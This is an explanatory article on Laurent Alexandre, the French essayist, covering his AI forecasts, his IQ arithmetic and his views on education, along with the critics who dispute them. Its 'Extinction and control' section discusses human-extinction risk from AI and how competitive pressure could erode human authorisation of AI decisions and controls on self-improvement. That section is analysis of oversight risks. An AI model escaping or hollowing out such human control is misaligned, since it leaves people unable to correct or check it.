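# Laurent Alexandre in French debates on artificial intelligence and superintelligence

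## Who is Laurent Alexandre, and why do French broadcasters invite him to talk about AI?

Laurent Alexandre, born in 1960, is a French urological surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist. He co-founded the health website Doctissimo, made a fortune from its sale, and has since become one of the best-known French speakers on artificial intelligence (AI). For about ten years he has argued that AI will overtake human intelligence and that French schools and politicians are not ready for it. He is not an AI researcher, and much of the quarrel about him starts there. (Nor is he the Laurent Alexandre who has sat in the National Assembly for the left-wing party La France Insoumise since 2022.)

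### Career

Alexandre qualified as a surgeon but did not work as one for long. According to *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, a profile in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, he went on to study at Sciences Po, took an MBA at the business school HEC and finished at the ENA, the school for senior civil servants. Instead of following the usual career in administration, he then built Doctissimo, modelled on an American medical site. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014) reports that he founded it in 2000 and that it was sold to the media group Lagardère for 139 million euros in 2008. He kept about half of that sum, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

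In 2010 Alexandre bought DNAVision, a Belgian company that sequences DNA, and in 2013 he took a stake in the business newspaper La Tribune. He also invested in start-ups and wrote a column for the weekly L'Express. When he told parliament in 2017 that doctors would have to hand decisions over to algorithms, he used the example of DNA sequencing, which by his figures yields twenty terabytes of raw data per patient, far more than anyone can study in a fifteen-minute consultation. His experience running a data-heavy medical business is probably the nearest he has to professional authority on AI.

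Some publications also call him a neurobiologist by training, including Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, a speaker's notice from the think tank Aspen France, the magazine The Progressive Post, and *La guerre des intelligences*, a book review from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. None of the four names a degree, laboratory or publication in neurobiology. The doctors' newspaper lists his diplomas individually and mentions none in the subject. European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* introduces him as a surgeon-urologist, essayist and entrepreneur, which matches his documented career. He often compares brains with machines, and a listener who takes him for a brain scientist will give those comparisons more weight than his known training supports.

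### Books

Alexandre came to AI through medicine. In *La mort de la mort* (2011), he argued that nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science were converging and would push life expectancy towards immortality. The book linked him with transhumanism, the view that technology should extend human abilities and lifespan. But he kept some distance from the movement in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre, les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine*, and attacked the "barbarians" of new technology who, he said, were about to take power over medicine. He later published a book on the defeat of cancer.

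Alexandre made AI his main subject in *La guerre des intelligences* (2017), which centres its argument on school. The publisher's summary contrasts the thirty years it takes to train a radiologist with the few hours it takes to train an AI, and raises the question of how human brains can stay complementary to machines. *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* (2019), written with the politician Jean-François Copé, extended the argument to politics.

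After ChatGPT appeared, Alexandre reworked his 2017 book and expanded it from 339 pages to 473. The new edition, *La guerre des intelligences* (2023), added the worldwide race to build a superintelligence and OpenAI head Sam Altman's part in it. Olivier Jehin, reviewing it for Agence Europe, thought it well worth reading and agreed that Europe has fallen far behind. He also found that Alexandre often presents a personal belief as a scientific conclusion and supports it with thin data. Jehin's examples were not about AI but about climate change and the claim that the world has never been safer.

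His two latest books deal with the nearer future. *Ne faites plus d'études* (2025), written with the essayist Olivier Babeau, attacks long university degrees. In *Laurent Alexandre*, an interview with the Belgian news site 21News, he recommended self-teaching and very short courses instead. *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* (2026), also co-written, treats the 2027 presidential election as France's last chance to prepare.

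### Four terms

A large language model is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Its developers split an enormous quantity of text into words and parts of words, then have the model predict each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct pieces more probable. After trillions of pieces, the model can continue almost any text, including a question that needs an answer. This first stage of training does not check whether statements are true, so models sometimes invent facts. Alexandre wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT does so "with disconcerting aplomb". Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the programme for an April hearing, the Assemblée nationale (2026) credited these "chains of thought" with giving models logical abilities and letting them correct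 their own errors.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches or exceeds humans across all intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed threshold. SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025) announces a radio programme in which three specialists discussed whether a common definition exists. Alexandre uses a stricter one, an AI that exceeds humans in every dimension. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human in every intellectual field, and he speaks of one "millions of times" more intelligent than a brain. Because his definition of AGI is close to that of superintelligence, it helps to check which one he means when he gives a date.

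Other people's dates for superintelligence have the same problem. *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, a podcast episode of November 2026, recounts how Elon Musk declared that the age of superintelligence had begun. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 160 years old, which he found with the company's model Claude. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, was unconvinced because current systems still fail at physical and practical tasks that a child learns naturally. Musk and LeCun disagree less about what Claude did than about whether superintelligence must include the ability to handle the physical world.

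In 2017 the French debate still used the older terms "weak" AI, for software that does particular tasks, and "strong" AI, for a machine with general and perhaps conscious intelligence. Alexandre added a "semi-strong" stage between them. Jean-Claude Heudin, a computer scientist who spoke at the same parliamentary hearing, thought the two categories too crude and proposed six levels, from below-human skill at a single task to an "ultimate" AI, which he expected never to see.

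IQ is a score that ranks a person's test result against a population. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so that

IQ = 100 + 15 × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations between the person and the average. About two people in three score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores above 130. Because the score is a rank, it has no unit of intelligence behind it: a person at 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person at 70. It also runs out. Among eight billion people the top rank would fall somewhere near 195, and beyond that there is nobody left to compare with. A machine can take a human IQ test, and its score shows how it did on those questions relative to people. "Millions of times more intelligent" has no place on such a scale.

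### On air and before parliament

Alexandre's breakthrough as a speaker on AI came from a parliamentary hearing on 19 January 2017, when he addressed OPECST, the office through which both chambers assess science and technology. The transcript, in de Ganay and Gillot (2017), *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, describes him only as an entrepreneur. L'Obs' profile *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017) reported that the video, a single fixed shot lasting twenty minutes, had a million views on Facebook within a week and 1.25 million by the time of publication.

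The transcript makes it easy to see why. Alexandre told the parliamentarians that a universal basic income was a suicidal idea that would lead to *Metropolis* in fifty years and *The Matrix* in a hundred. When he finished, Dominique Gillot, the senator in the chair, exclaimed that everyone was speechless, and Alexandre replied that he had been holding back.

Alexandre was already among the most sought-after speakers in France, according to L'Obs, which ranked him with the philosopher Luc Ferry and the economist Nicolas Bouzou and said such speakers could charge between 5,000 and 12,000 euros an appearance. In *Les hallucinations d'un transhumaniste* (2023), Nicolas Neysen, who teaches digital strategy at HEC Liège, calls him a regular on French television and compares a talk Alexandre gave to a company congress in Belgium to stand-up comedy. Neysen meant this as a criticism, but he conceded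 that the jokes worked and that the delivery was masterly. A surgeon and ENA graduate who can hold an audience's attention and whose thesis fits in one sentence is an attractive guest for a producer.

The appearances with firm dates are either parliamentary or online. They include Thinkerview's live interview *Laurent Alexandre : Intelligence artificielle* (2017) and an episode of the podcast Monde Numérique, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* (2026).

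| Date | Setting | With | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2016 | Parliament, hearing by the OPECST rapporteurs | Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot | AI, for their report | de Ganay and Gillot |
| 19 January 2017 | Senate, OPECST public hearing | Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, Henri Verdier, Jean-Christophe Baillie, Jean-Claude Heudin | Political, social and economic effects of AI | de Ganay and Gillot |
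| 8 November 2017 | Thinkerview, live online | Interviewer only | AI | Thinkerview |
| November 2026 | Monde Numérique, podcast | Interviewer only | AI and the 2027 presidential election | *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* |

He has also debated what AI will do to civilisation with the mathematician and philosopher Olivier Rey at a colloquium. The Patriots for Europe Foundation (2025) published the proceedings.

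### The quarrel over his expertise

Well before ChatGPT, scientists were objecting to the attention Alexandre received. In April 2018 the geneticist Axel Kahn and twenty researchers published an article in Le Monde against his statements on the heritability of intelligence, and Kahn called him a propagandist. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une réfutation non scientifique, selon le Pr Jean-François Toussaint*, Toussaint, a professor who works on the limits of human longevity, described Alexandre as a man of letters who had never published a peer-reviewed study supporting his theses. Toussaint was defending his own research, which Alexandre had called absurd. Their dispute concerned lifespan, but Alexandre has no research record in AI either.

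Neysen's column is more useful because he checked a claim Alexandre made at the congress, that AI shows more empathy than doctors, who get tired and hungry. Researchers at the University of California did find that evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over doctors' answers and judged them more empathetic. But the chatbot's answers ran from 168 to 245 words and the doctors' from 17 to 62, so length alone may have made the chatbot's seem more caring. The experiment also used only written answers, while other studies have found that a doctor's gaze and body language do much to convey empathy. Neysen notes that the researchers had pointed out both limits, but Alexandre didn't mention them.

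The column's other two objections differ in strength. Alexandre had called AI green because a machine can do a given task with less environmental impact than a person. Neysen fairly answered that this leaves out the growth in total use and the electricity used for training (about 10 gigawatt-hours for the model behind the first ChatGPT, by the estimate he cites). But he answers the forecast that IT departments will absorb human resources mostly with the opposite forecast, that companies will need human managers more than ever.

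At the 2017 hearing, Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who chaired the government's advisory council on employment, said she was struck by "so many certainties" about something so hard to predict. She was sitting next to an investor, and although she named nobody, she added that some people have an interest in exaggerating how fast technology spreads, because promising a breakthrough within two years makes it easier to raise money.

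The media have their own incentives. Atlantico lists Alexandre among the contributors to *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), a piece on the risk of human extinction that it advertises as offering the views of "experts and researchers". Six days later, Prévost (2026) criticised this kind of coverage in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, a column for the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images. He called it a failure of journalism and a media panic that delights the industry. His headline and summary do not name Alexandre; they target stories about a machine "civilisation" of hackers and the prophecies of a former insider. In *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), the trade-union magazine NVO blames technology bosses, arguing that they use the fear of extinction to steer regulation. These pieces criticise a genre in which Alexandre works, and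 it would be unfair to count them as criticisms of him.

Broadcasters do not all choose the same kind of guest. The France Culture programme on AGI featured a computer science professor, a philosopher of AI ethics and an engineer who writes on AI. Heudin told the 2017 hearing that some media, fortunately, do their job, and that he was a regular on a France Inter science programme.

Alexandre has replied in modest terms. He told L'Obs that he was no Chantecler, the rooster in Edmond Rostand's play who believes that his crowing makes the sun rise, and the magazine summed up his position as that of a populariser at most. He told Carrère-Gée that he had called the future unpredictable and had no certainties. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his speech. Although he called one passage a guess, he also stated flatly that AI would surpass the best radiologists before 2030.

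He implies a stronger defence in the Monde Numérique interview. He points out that researchers who had insisted AI would never solve high-level mathematics now find that it can outdo them, and that many politicians who will have to decide about AI do not even use it. The first point is a good one after the Riemann proof. Even experts in a field could underestimate what was coming, and a layman who followed the trend could do better. But this does not excuse dropping the caveats from a study, since keeping them requires care but no special training.

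His relation to the specialists has also changed. In 2017 he relied on LeCun when discussing radiologists and for the view that nobody need fear a *Terminator* scenario before 2035. A populariser can rely on specialists in this way, and readers can check his claims against theirs. According to Mind Map IA, a website of notes on AI, he appeared with Babeau before a National Assembly mission in April 2026. By then he was attacking the engineer Luc Julia as far too reassuring. When he overrules engineers on a question of engineering, he is claiming more than a populariser's role and needs evidence of his own.

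## Is he right that AI is about to surpass human intelligence?

Alexandre has been right about the direction. AI has improved faster than many specialists expected, and by late 2026 it outperforms nearly everyone at a growning number of intellectual tasks. His numbers are much less reliable. Several come from people who sell AI, and basic arithmetic shows that his IQ figures don't make sense.

### Forecasts from 2017 to 2026

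According to Luc Picard (2018), an emeritus professor of neuroradiology who reviewed *La guerre des intelligences* (2017) for the medical journal Hegel, Alexandre warned in the book that from the 2030s people would need a much higher IQ to stay competitive with AI. He also expected orthodontists to disappear around 2030 and doctors to be left with the role of today's nurses. Picard found such predictions probably exaggerated but worth thinking about. Alexandre also imagined an AI with self-awareness and free will, though elsewhere in the book he wondered how far a human being can be reduced to a program.

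GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, shortened his horizon. On 19 June of that year he told a colloquium in Paris that AGI was probably only a few years away. His talk, printed in the Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*, set out four scenarios for politicians to plan around:

1. A glass ceiling, with little progress beyond GPT-4.
2. Fast progress that stops short of AGI.
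3. AGI, in his strict sense.
4. Superintelligence.

The last three scenarios describe successive levels of AI capability. Alexandre gave no probabilities. He told his audience that experts favoured the third scenario, but a little later he made the much weaker claim that "some experts", rightly or wrongly, were convinced AGI would come soon. For superintelligence he relied on Sam Altman, whom he quoted as absolutely certain that it would arrive before 2032.

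| Made in | Forecast | Due | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | AI surpasses the best radiologists | Before 2030 | Alexandre |
| 2017 | People need a much higher IQ to compete with AI | From the 2030s | Alexandre |
| June 2023 | Robots running GPT-4 and GPT-5 go on sale | Autumn 2023 | Alexandre |
| June 2023 | AGI arrives | Within "a few years" | Alexandre |
| June 2023 | Superintelligence arrives | Before 2032 | Altman, quoted by Alexandre |
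| June 2023 | Models reach a million times GPT-4's intelligence | 2032 | The head of Nvidia, quoted by Alexandre |
| January 2025 | Human intelligence is a thousandth of AI's | 2035 | Alexandre |
| November 2026 | AI surpasses nearly all humans | 2027 | Alexandre |

In a podcast interview in November 2026, Alexandre said that superintelligence will arrive under the next French president, whose term runs from 2027 to 2032. He took that window from Altman three years earlier, and he deserves some credit for not pushing it back as it came nearer. His prediction that robots running GPT-5 would be on sale in autumn 2023 was wrong, since OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

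Altman and the head of Nvidia both profit when people believe such forecasts. Laurence Devillers, a Sorbonne professor who works on the ethics of AI, makes this complaint in general terms in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*, though she was not responding to Alexandre. A motive to exaggerate does not make a forecast false, but it is a good reason not to treat the two men as neutral experts, as Alexandre more or less presented them.

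### The IQ figures

Picard notes that Alexandre concedes in his 2017 book that IQ is a crude measure, but still rests a large part of his argument on it. Alexandre relied on IQ again in June 2023, when he gave GPT-4 a score of 155 and said that this put it above 99.989% of the French, with only 20,000 people in the country ahead of it.

The percentage is about right. A score of 155 lies

z = (155 − 100) / 15 ≈ 3.67

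standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve about 0.012% of people score higher, or one in 8,100. The head count is wrong. France has some 68 million inhabitants, and 0.011% of them is about 7,500 people. For 20,000 to be ahead, France would need about 180 million inhabitants, or GPT-4 an IQ of about 152.

That slip matters less than what the 155 measures. Alexandre mentioned in passing that he meant *verbal* IQ, the part of a test that covers areas such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Psychologists can infer a lot from a person's verbal score because human abilities tend to go together, so somebody with a huge vocabulary is usually good at puzzles too. There was no reason to assume the same of a language model, which has processed more text than anyone could read and may still fail at something a child finds easy. Scores at the top of the scale are also partly guesswork,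 because test designers typically set their norms on a sample of a couple of thousand people, and most samples of that size contain nobody above 155.

Then he set the score in motion. ChatGPT, he said, was gaining three IQ points a month. Starting from 155 in June 2023, that gives

155 + 3 × 41 = 278

in November 2026. An IQ of 278 would belong to one person in roughly 10³², and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. At this rate the models would have passed the top human rank, near 195, in the summer of 2024. They did go on improving after that, but no IQ score could record it.

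By January 2025, the pace attributed to Alexandre had increased. *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcaster's account of a dinner debate at the think tank Cercle Humania, credits him with claiming that AI gains one IQ point every 4.5 days and that within a decade human intelligence will amount to a thousandth of AI's. The two claims are inconsistent. One point every 4.5 days is 81 points a year, or about 810 in ten years. Even if IQ were a quantity like weight, which it is not, AI would finish at around 1,000, ten times the human average. At that rate, a thousandfold lead would take more than 1,200 years. Reaching it in ten would require AI's intelligence to double every year rather than gain a fixed number of points.

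IQ is a rank, so one IQ cannot be a thousand times another. This would be true even if the gain were accelerating, as Alexandre could argue.

On a more charitable reading, he was adding up all the thinking done on Earth by people and machines. In 2023 he quoted Altman as expecting that total to double every 18 months, which would be about a hundredfold increase in ten years. The head of Nvidia predicted a million times GPT-4 by 2032, which would require a doubling every five and a half months. These figures are so far apart that they probably describe different things. Nvidia's most likely describes computing power, which does have a unit of measurement. But a million times more computation does not make a model a million times better at any particular task.

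Neysen, the Liège professor who criticised Alexandre's congress talk, went further and called it nonsense to put a biological brain and an AI on the same footing. That is too sweeping, because a person and a machine can do the same job by quite different means, and one can compare their results as long as the job is specified.

### What AI could do by late 2026

AI has advanced so far beyond GPT-4 on specific tasks that the idea of a glass ceiling can be ruled out. The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?*, published by Live Science that month, reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents, programs that work through a task on their own, found the solution in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge proved the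 Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early December by an analyst who writes as djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

Alexandre also said in 2023 that the world was entering an age of almost unlimited free intelligence, which was one of his better predictions. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost about 0.04 cents a question.

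Alexandre's claim about AGI is harder to accept, because he meant AI that exceeds people in every dimension, and language models often fail when they have to control a body. In the same talk he looked forward to robot window cleaners that could discuss quantum physics and Leibniz within a few years. Conversation has proved easier for AI than physical work. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks, and reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

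In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable when a person or, better still, a program can check the result. Programs can check proofs and test code, so a company can let a model try millions of times and reinforce whatever worked. No program can tell whether a doctor broke bad news well or a ministry chose the right reform, which probably explains much of the gap.

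Programming has both kinds of task. Models now get nearly full marks on the older tests, which only check whether code runs correctly. FrontierCode 2.0 grades whether a software project's maintainers would accept the change. Anthropic reported in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable scored 49.1% on this test, the best result in its comparison.

Alexandre's latest forecast is that AI should surpass nearly all humans in 2027, though the line used to advertise the interview dropped the "nearly". His evidence was that this had already happened in mathematics, which is about the most verifiable field. If he means questions with checkable answers, his date is, if anything, late. If he means every dimension, as his own definition of AGI requires, success in mathematics is weak evidence, and one year seems short for closing the gap in robotics and in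 work that depends on judgement. Still, progress since 2023 has been so fast that ruling out even this broader forecast would be rash.

### Luc Julia and other opponents

The engineer Luc Julia, scientific director at Renault, has argued nearly the opposite since he published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* in 2019. Interstices, a French site on computing research, summarises his view that today's AI is a powerful tool, very different from its portrayal in pop culture and science fiction. Julia holds that what people call AI is a set of specialised tools, each good at the job it was built for. On this view, there is no single artificial intelligence that could overtake human intelligence.

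Alexandre attacked this position on 7 April 2026 before a mission of the National Assembly's committee on culture and education. In a clip of the hearing that circulated on X, he urged the deputies to "stop the denial". He argued that AI was no longer a mere assistant, because models such as Claude already outdid experts at several intellectual tasks, most visibly programming. Julia was not there to answer him. *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026) shows that Julia testified alone near the start of the mission, and Alexandre much later, at a round table with his co-author Olivier Babeau and the philosopher Luc Ferry.

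"Specialised" is no longer accurate. It described the AI of 2019 well enough, when one program played chess and another recognised speech, but by 2026 a single language model can write code, prove theorems and steer a simulated robot. "Tool" is harder to dispute, and the evidence Alexandre gave the deputies does not address it. An excavator digs better than any labourer and is still a tool. To refute Julia on this point, Alexandre would need evidence of AI that pursues its own aims, and skill at programming, however great, is not evidence of that. Even the agents that solved Navier–Stokes were working on a problem that people had posed.

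The mission's president, Roger Chudeau, drew on both men in his foreword. He dismissed the "sterile" choice between millenarian fear of technology and blissful enthusiasm for it. He called AI a formidable tool, using Julia's word, and agreed with Alexandre that its power is multiplying at considerable speed.

Alexandre has also debated the question with the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven. LCP's *Temps forts* (2025), the parliamentary television channel's programme guide, announced their 55-minute debate, "Is AI stronger than humans?", for 13 June 2025. Enthoven had written a book to show that no machine can equal a human mind, while the channel introduced Alexandre as convinced that a clash between human and artificial intelligence was inevitable. Both could be right, because Enthoven's thesis concerns what a mind is, and a machine might outperform every living mathematician without having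 one. For the same reason, his thesis is of little help to a viewer who wants to know whether a machine will soon do their job.

Alexandre cites Yann LeCun, who knows far more about AI than Alexandre or Julia, as an authority in his talks. In 2023 he named LeCun among those who expect AI to bring a second Renaissance. But LeCun's view of what current systems can do seems closer to Julia's.

### Extinction and control

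Alexandre has raised the idea that AI might eliminate humanity since at least 2017, when he reminded readers that *Homo sapiens* had eliminated the Neanderthals. In June 2023 he told his audience about the 22-word statement, signed by Altman and Bill Gates among others, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He did not give a probability of extinction himself. He also complained that the "hysteria" since ChatGPT's release was making reasoned debate difficult.

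In November 2026 he said that, from a purely rational point of view, AI might govern better than politicians do. But he thought giving it power would be extremely dangerous, because he saw it as an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity. He proposed that AI should not improve itself without human control or make decisions without human authorisation.

This is partly consistent with his call to speed up. When he declared in 2023 that "we must gallop", he meant that families, companies and political parties should master AI tools before their competitors did. A country can adopt AI quickly and still strictly regulate the laboratories that build it.

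His argument for adopting AI quickly is also an argument against his second limit. He told the same audience that a company will inevitably go bankrupt if its managers take three days to do what GPT-5 will do in 12 seconds. A manager who reads and approves each of an AI's decisions needs much longer than 12 seconds, so a rival that skips this check will be faster.

The first limit has a similar problem. Alexandre rejected a ban on AI, arguing that French children would end up with Mandarin as their first language and French as a regional option. A laboratory could make much the same argument against any curb on self-improvement, since it may lose to a competitor that doesn't hold back. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Rules on self-improvement would have to bind both American and Chinese companies, and faster adoption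 of AI in France does nothing to bring about such an agreement.

Olivier Rey, his opponent at the colloquium, accepted that a country that falls behind in the AI race will be dominated, as China was in the nineteenth century. But he argued that people who leave their thinking to machines lose the faculties they no longer exercise, until they can do nothing without instructions. If Rey is right, human authorisation could become a formality well before anybody abolishes it. People can refuse a bad decision only if they can recognise it, and Alexandre forecasts that AI will be more intelligent than nearly everyone who might be asked to approve its decisions.

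## What does he want schools and universities to do, and who disagrees?

Alexandre wants education to make people complementary to AI, able to do what it does not do and to use it well for the rest. He has kept this goal since *La guerre des intelligences* (2017), which called for remaking school, but his advice on how to reach it has changed. In 2023 he recommended a broad general education and daily practice with ChatGPT. By 2025 he was advising young people to skip long degrees. The 2023 advice has held up fairly well, but the employment figures give little support to the 2025 advice.

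### The argument

He argues that if AI supplies reasoning almost free, employers will stop paying people to do slowly what it does in seconds. According to the Patriots for Europe Foundation's proceedings of the June 2023 Paris colloquium, he also said that technical knowledge now lasts less than five years on average. On this view, what children learn today will be worthless by the time they finish studying and find a job. A narrow specialist's skill soon goes out of date, and AI can perform it anyway. He therefore wants schools to turn out generalists who read widely, master the tools and can move from one wave of technology to the next.

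Alexandre cited no study for the five-year figure. It is plausible for a programming tool, but much less so for anatomy, algebra or contract law, and an average hides the difference. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his later remedy, because a very short course has little room for anything except current tools, and knowledge of those dates fastest. A child who started practising on GPT-4 in 2023 learned a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Some habits carry over, such as asking precise questions and checking the answers, but a good general education teaches those too.

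### From general culture to "stop studying"

In 2023 Alexandre still relied mainly on institutions to prepare the French for "the economy of ChatGPT". He wanted schools, universities and adult training rebuilt from top to bottom for that sole purpose, and he called the failure to do so a political crime. Meanwhile, he wanted families to have their children spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4. That comes to at least 365 hours a year, more than two-fifths of the 864 hours that French primary schools teach.

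He also said that using GPT-4 well was as hard as the mathematics needed to enter Polytechnique, France's most selective engineering school. If so, few people would manage it, which is a problem for a plan he meant for everyone.

Two years later he had more or less given up on universities. In his interview with 21News about *Ne faites plus d'études* (2025), he said that they send young people to the slaughter. He argued that they were in trouble even before AI because they admitted students who were not intelligent or brave enough to be there. He said that if he were 18, he would found a start-up immediately. But teaching oneself takes more discipline than following a course with a timetable and exams, so the students whose courage he doubts are probably the least able to follow his advice.

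In the November 2026 podcast *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he talked about reform again, complaining that university leaders plan for the future without even mentioning AI and that nobody tells students which jobs to prepare for. He said courses need rethinking so that young people learn to work with AI. He could support reform and still tell students to stay away from university, if he thinks they should stay away until universities change.

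### The debate with Olivier Rey

Alexandre defended the 2023 version of his programme against the philosopher Olivier Rey at a party foundation's conference, where both had room to develop their arguments.

Rey told Alexandre that he thought exactly the opposite about education. He argued that people use AI well only if they first grow up away from it. His main reason came from the philosopher Simone Weil, who held that the essential purpose of education is to develop attention, and that the subject matters less than the effort of concentrating on it. Rey thought early, constant contact with AI keeps attention from developing. He recalled that the philosopher Michel Serres had praised Google for finding a line of Virgil at once, when the search used to take him half a day. Rey said Serres wanted the line because he had grown up without Google and had acquired a taste for Virgil.

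Rey also had a practical reason. ChatGPT could state Fermat's last theorem correctly, but when someone asked for Fermat's "medium" theorem, which does not exist, it made one up, saying that there is always a prime between two consecutive whole numbers. There is no whole number between 4 and 5, for example, but a pupil has to understand that to notice the mistake. Alexandre said in 2026 that such inventions are disappearing. Fewer errors make the tool safer but also give pupils less reason to check its answers.

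Rey's other evidence was weaker. He said that people in Silicon Valley had created screen-free schools for their own children, that China rations young people's screen time, and that Sweden had recognised the "disaster" of digital schooling and was turning back. As an examiner for Polytechnique, he had seen Chinese and Vietnamese candidates overtake the French, which he attributed to the old-fashioned teaching their countries had kept. He gave no figures for any of this, and the performance of candidates for an elite engineering school is poor evidence about ordinary classrooms.

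Alexandre answered that Rey had misunderstood him and that he was not proposing to leave children in front of TikTok for 12 hours a day. He wanted them to read a great deal and acquire an excellent general culture, which he called indispensable, quoting Charles de Gaulle's description of it as the school of command. But he said they should also learn the tools, since nobody would be able to work without them. He dismissed the tech-free schools as a tiny minority whose importance people exaggerate. Without giving figures, he said it was not a "statistically significant reality" that Silicon Valley's billionaires keep their children away from technology.

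The two men agreed more than Rey's opening suggested. Both wanted children to know a lot themselves, and both thought France had to keep up in AI. They disagreed about whether children should learn AI alongside general culture, as Alexandre wanted, or after it, as Rey did. Neither said at what age a child should start, which is a serious gap because a six-year-old learning to read and a 17-year-old revising physics are very different cases.

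Rey also weakened his own position. Asked whether long studies help people adapt to AI, he said that someone without a school-leaving certificate who had spent three years learning to use AI would obviously outperform a humanities PhD. Alexandre would make a similar argument in 2025.

### Learning with AI

In his 2023 talk, Alexandre reported a far bolder forecast, which he attributed to Bill Gates. He said that by 2025 people would no longer rely on teachers to teach their children to read, because GPT-4's successors would be so much better at it. The forecast, as Alexandre told it, was wrong. The models improved enormously, but schools did not replace teachers with them. In July 2026 the parliamentary report by Chudeau and Calvez described the use of AI in French education as still largely experimental or dependent on teachers' own initiative.

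On 5 October 2025, Alexandre said on the radio station Europe 1 that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. François Félix, in *(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative*, an essay on the website of the gymnase in Nyon, a Swiss upper secondary school, replies that Alexandre can say this only because his earlier education taught him to weigh the chatbot's answers, compare them with other information and select what he needs. Pupils who start with the chatbot won't have that training. The criticism is fair, since Alexandre has many degrees.

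Félix supports his point with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, released in June 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people aged 18 to 39 write essays over four months while sensors recorded the electrical activity of their brains. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tool. By Félix's account, the ChatGPT users were up to 60% more productive, but 83% of them could not accurately recall what they had written a few minutes earlier, compared with 10% of the people who worked unaided.

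For the last session, the researchers took ChatGPT away from the people who had started with it and gave it to those who had started with no tools. Brain activity fell further in the first group and peaked in the second. This result bears most directly on the debate because it supports Rey's view that students should think first and use the machine later. But each group had only about 18 people, all adults, and brain activity is not a measure of learning. It is also unsurprising that people forget an essay that software largely wrote for them.

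Atlantico's *IA à l'école* (2026) presents a much bigger study that comes closer to the classroom. David Strömberg's research for the Centre for Economic Policy Research covered 26,811 pupils and found mainly that AI improved homework marks but worsened exam results. One would expect this if pupils let AI do the exercises and then sat the exam without having practised.

The AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (2025) warned in a presentation that very few studies examine how pupils use these tools and with what effects. One study he described involved just 72 pupils aged 13 to 15. He classed having AI do homework as a problem, and using it for quizzes and explanations as interesting but in need of evaluation. Alexandre's hour a day could be spent either way, so his advice is incomplete, and a parent who follows it exactly could do harm.

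Félix goes further and argues that ChatGPT cannot replace a teacher in basic learning because it does not know what it is saying. This is less convincing, since pupils learn from textbooks, which understand nothing either. His stronger objection is that a chatbot delivers the finished reasoning, whereas a textbook leaves the pupil to put the information together.

### Are degrees still worth it?

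According to 21News, Alexandre believes that a degree no longer brings the advantage it once did. The French statistics office, Insee (2025), published figures from its 2023 employment survey for people who had left education one to four years earlier. "Bac" is the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school, and "bac+5" means five years of study after it, the level of a master's degree.

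| Highest qualification | Unemployment rate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Bac+5 or more | 6.8% |
| Bac+3 or bac+4 | 10.7% |
| Bac+2 | 11.0% |
| Baccalauréat or equivalent | 18.2% |
| Vocational certificate (CAP, BEP) | 17.5% |
| None, or lower secondary certificate | 42.4% |

The unemployment rate was more than two and a half times as high among those who had stopped at the baccalauréat as among those with a master's. Studying does not account for the whole gap, because people who complete a master's were often already stronger pupils. The survey also dates from the year after ChatGPT's release, too early for AI to have changed hiring much, so it cannot refute a forecast about the 2030s. But master's graduates still had a large advantage shortly before Alexandre said it was gone.

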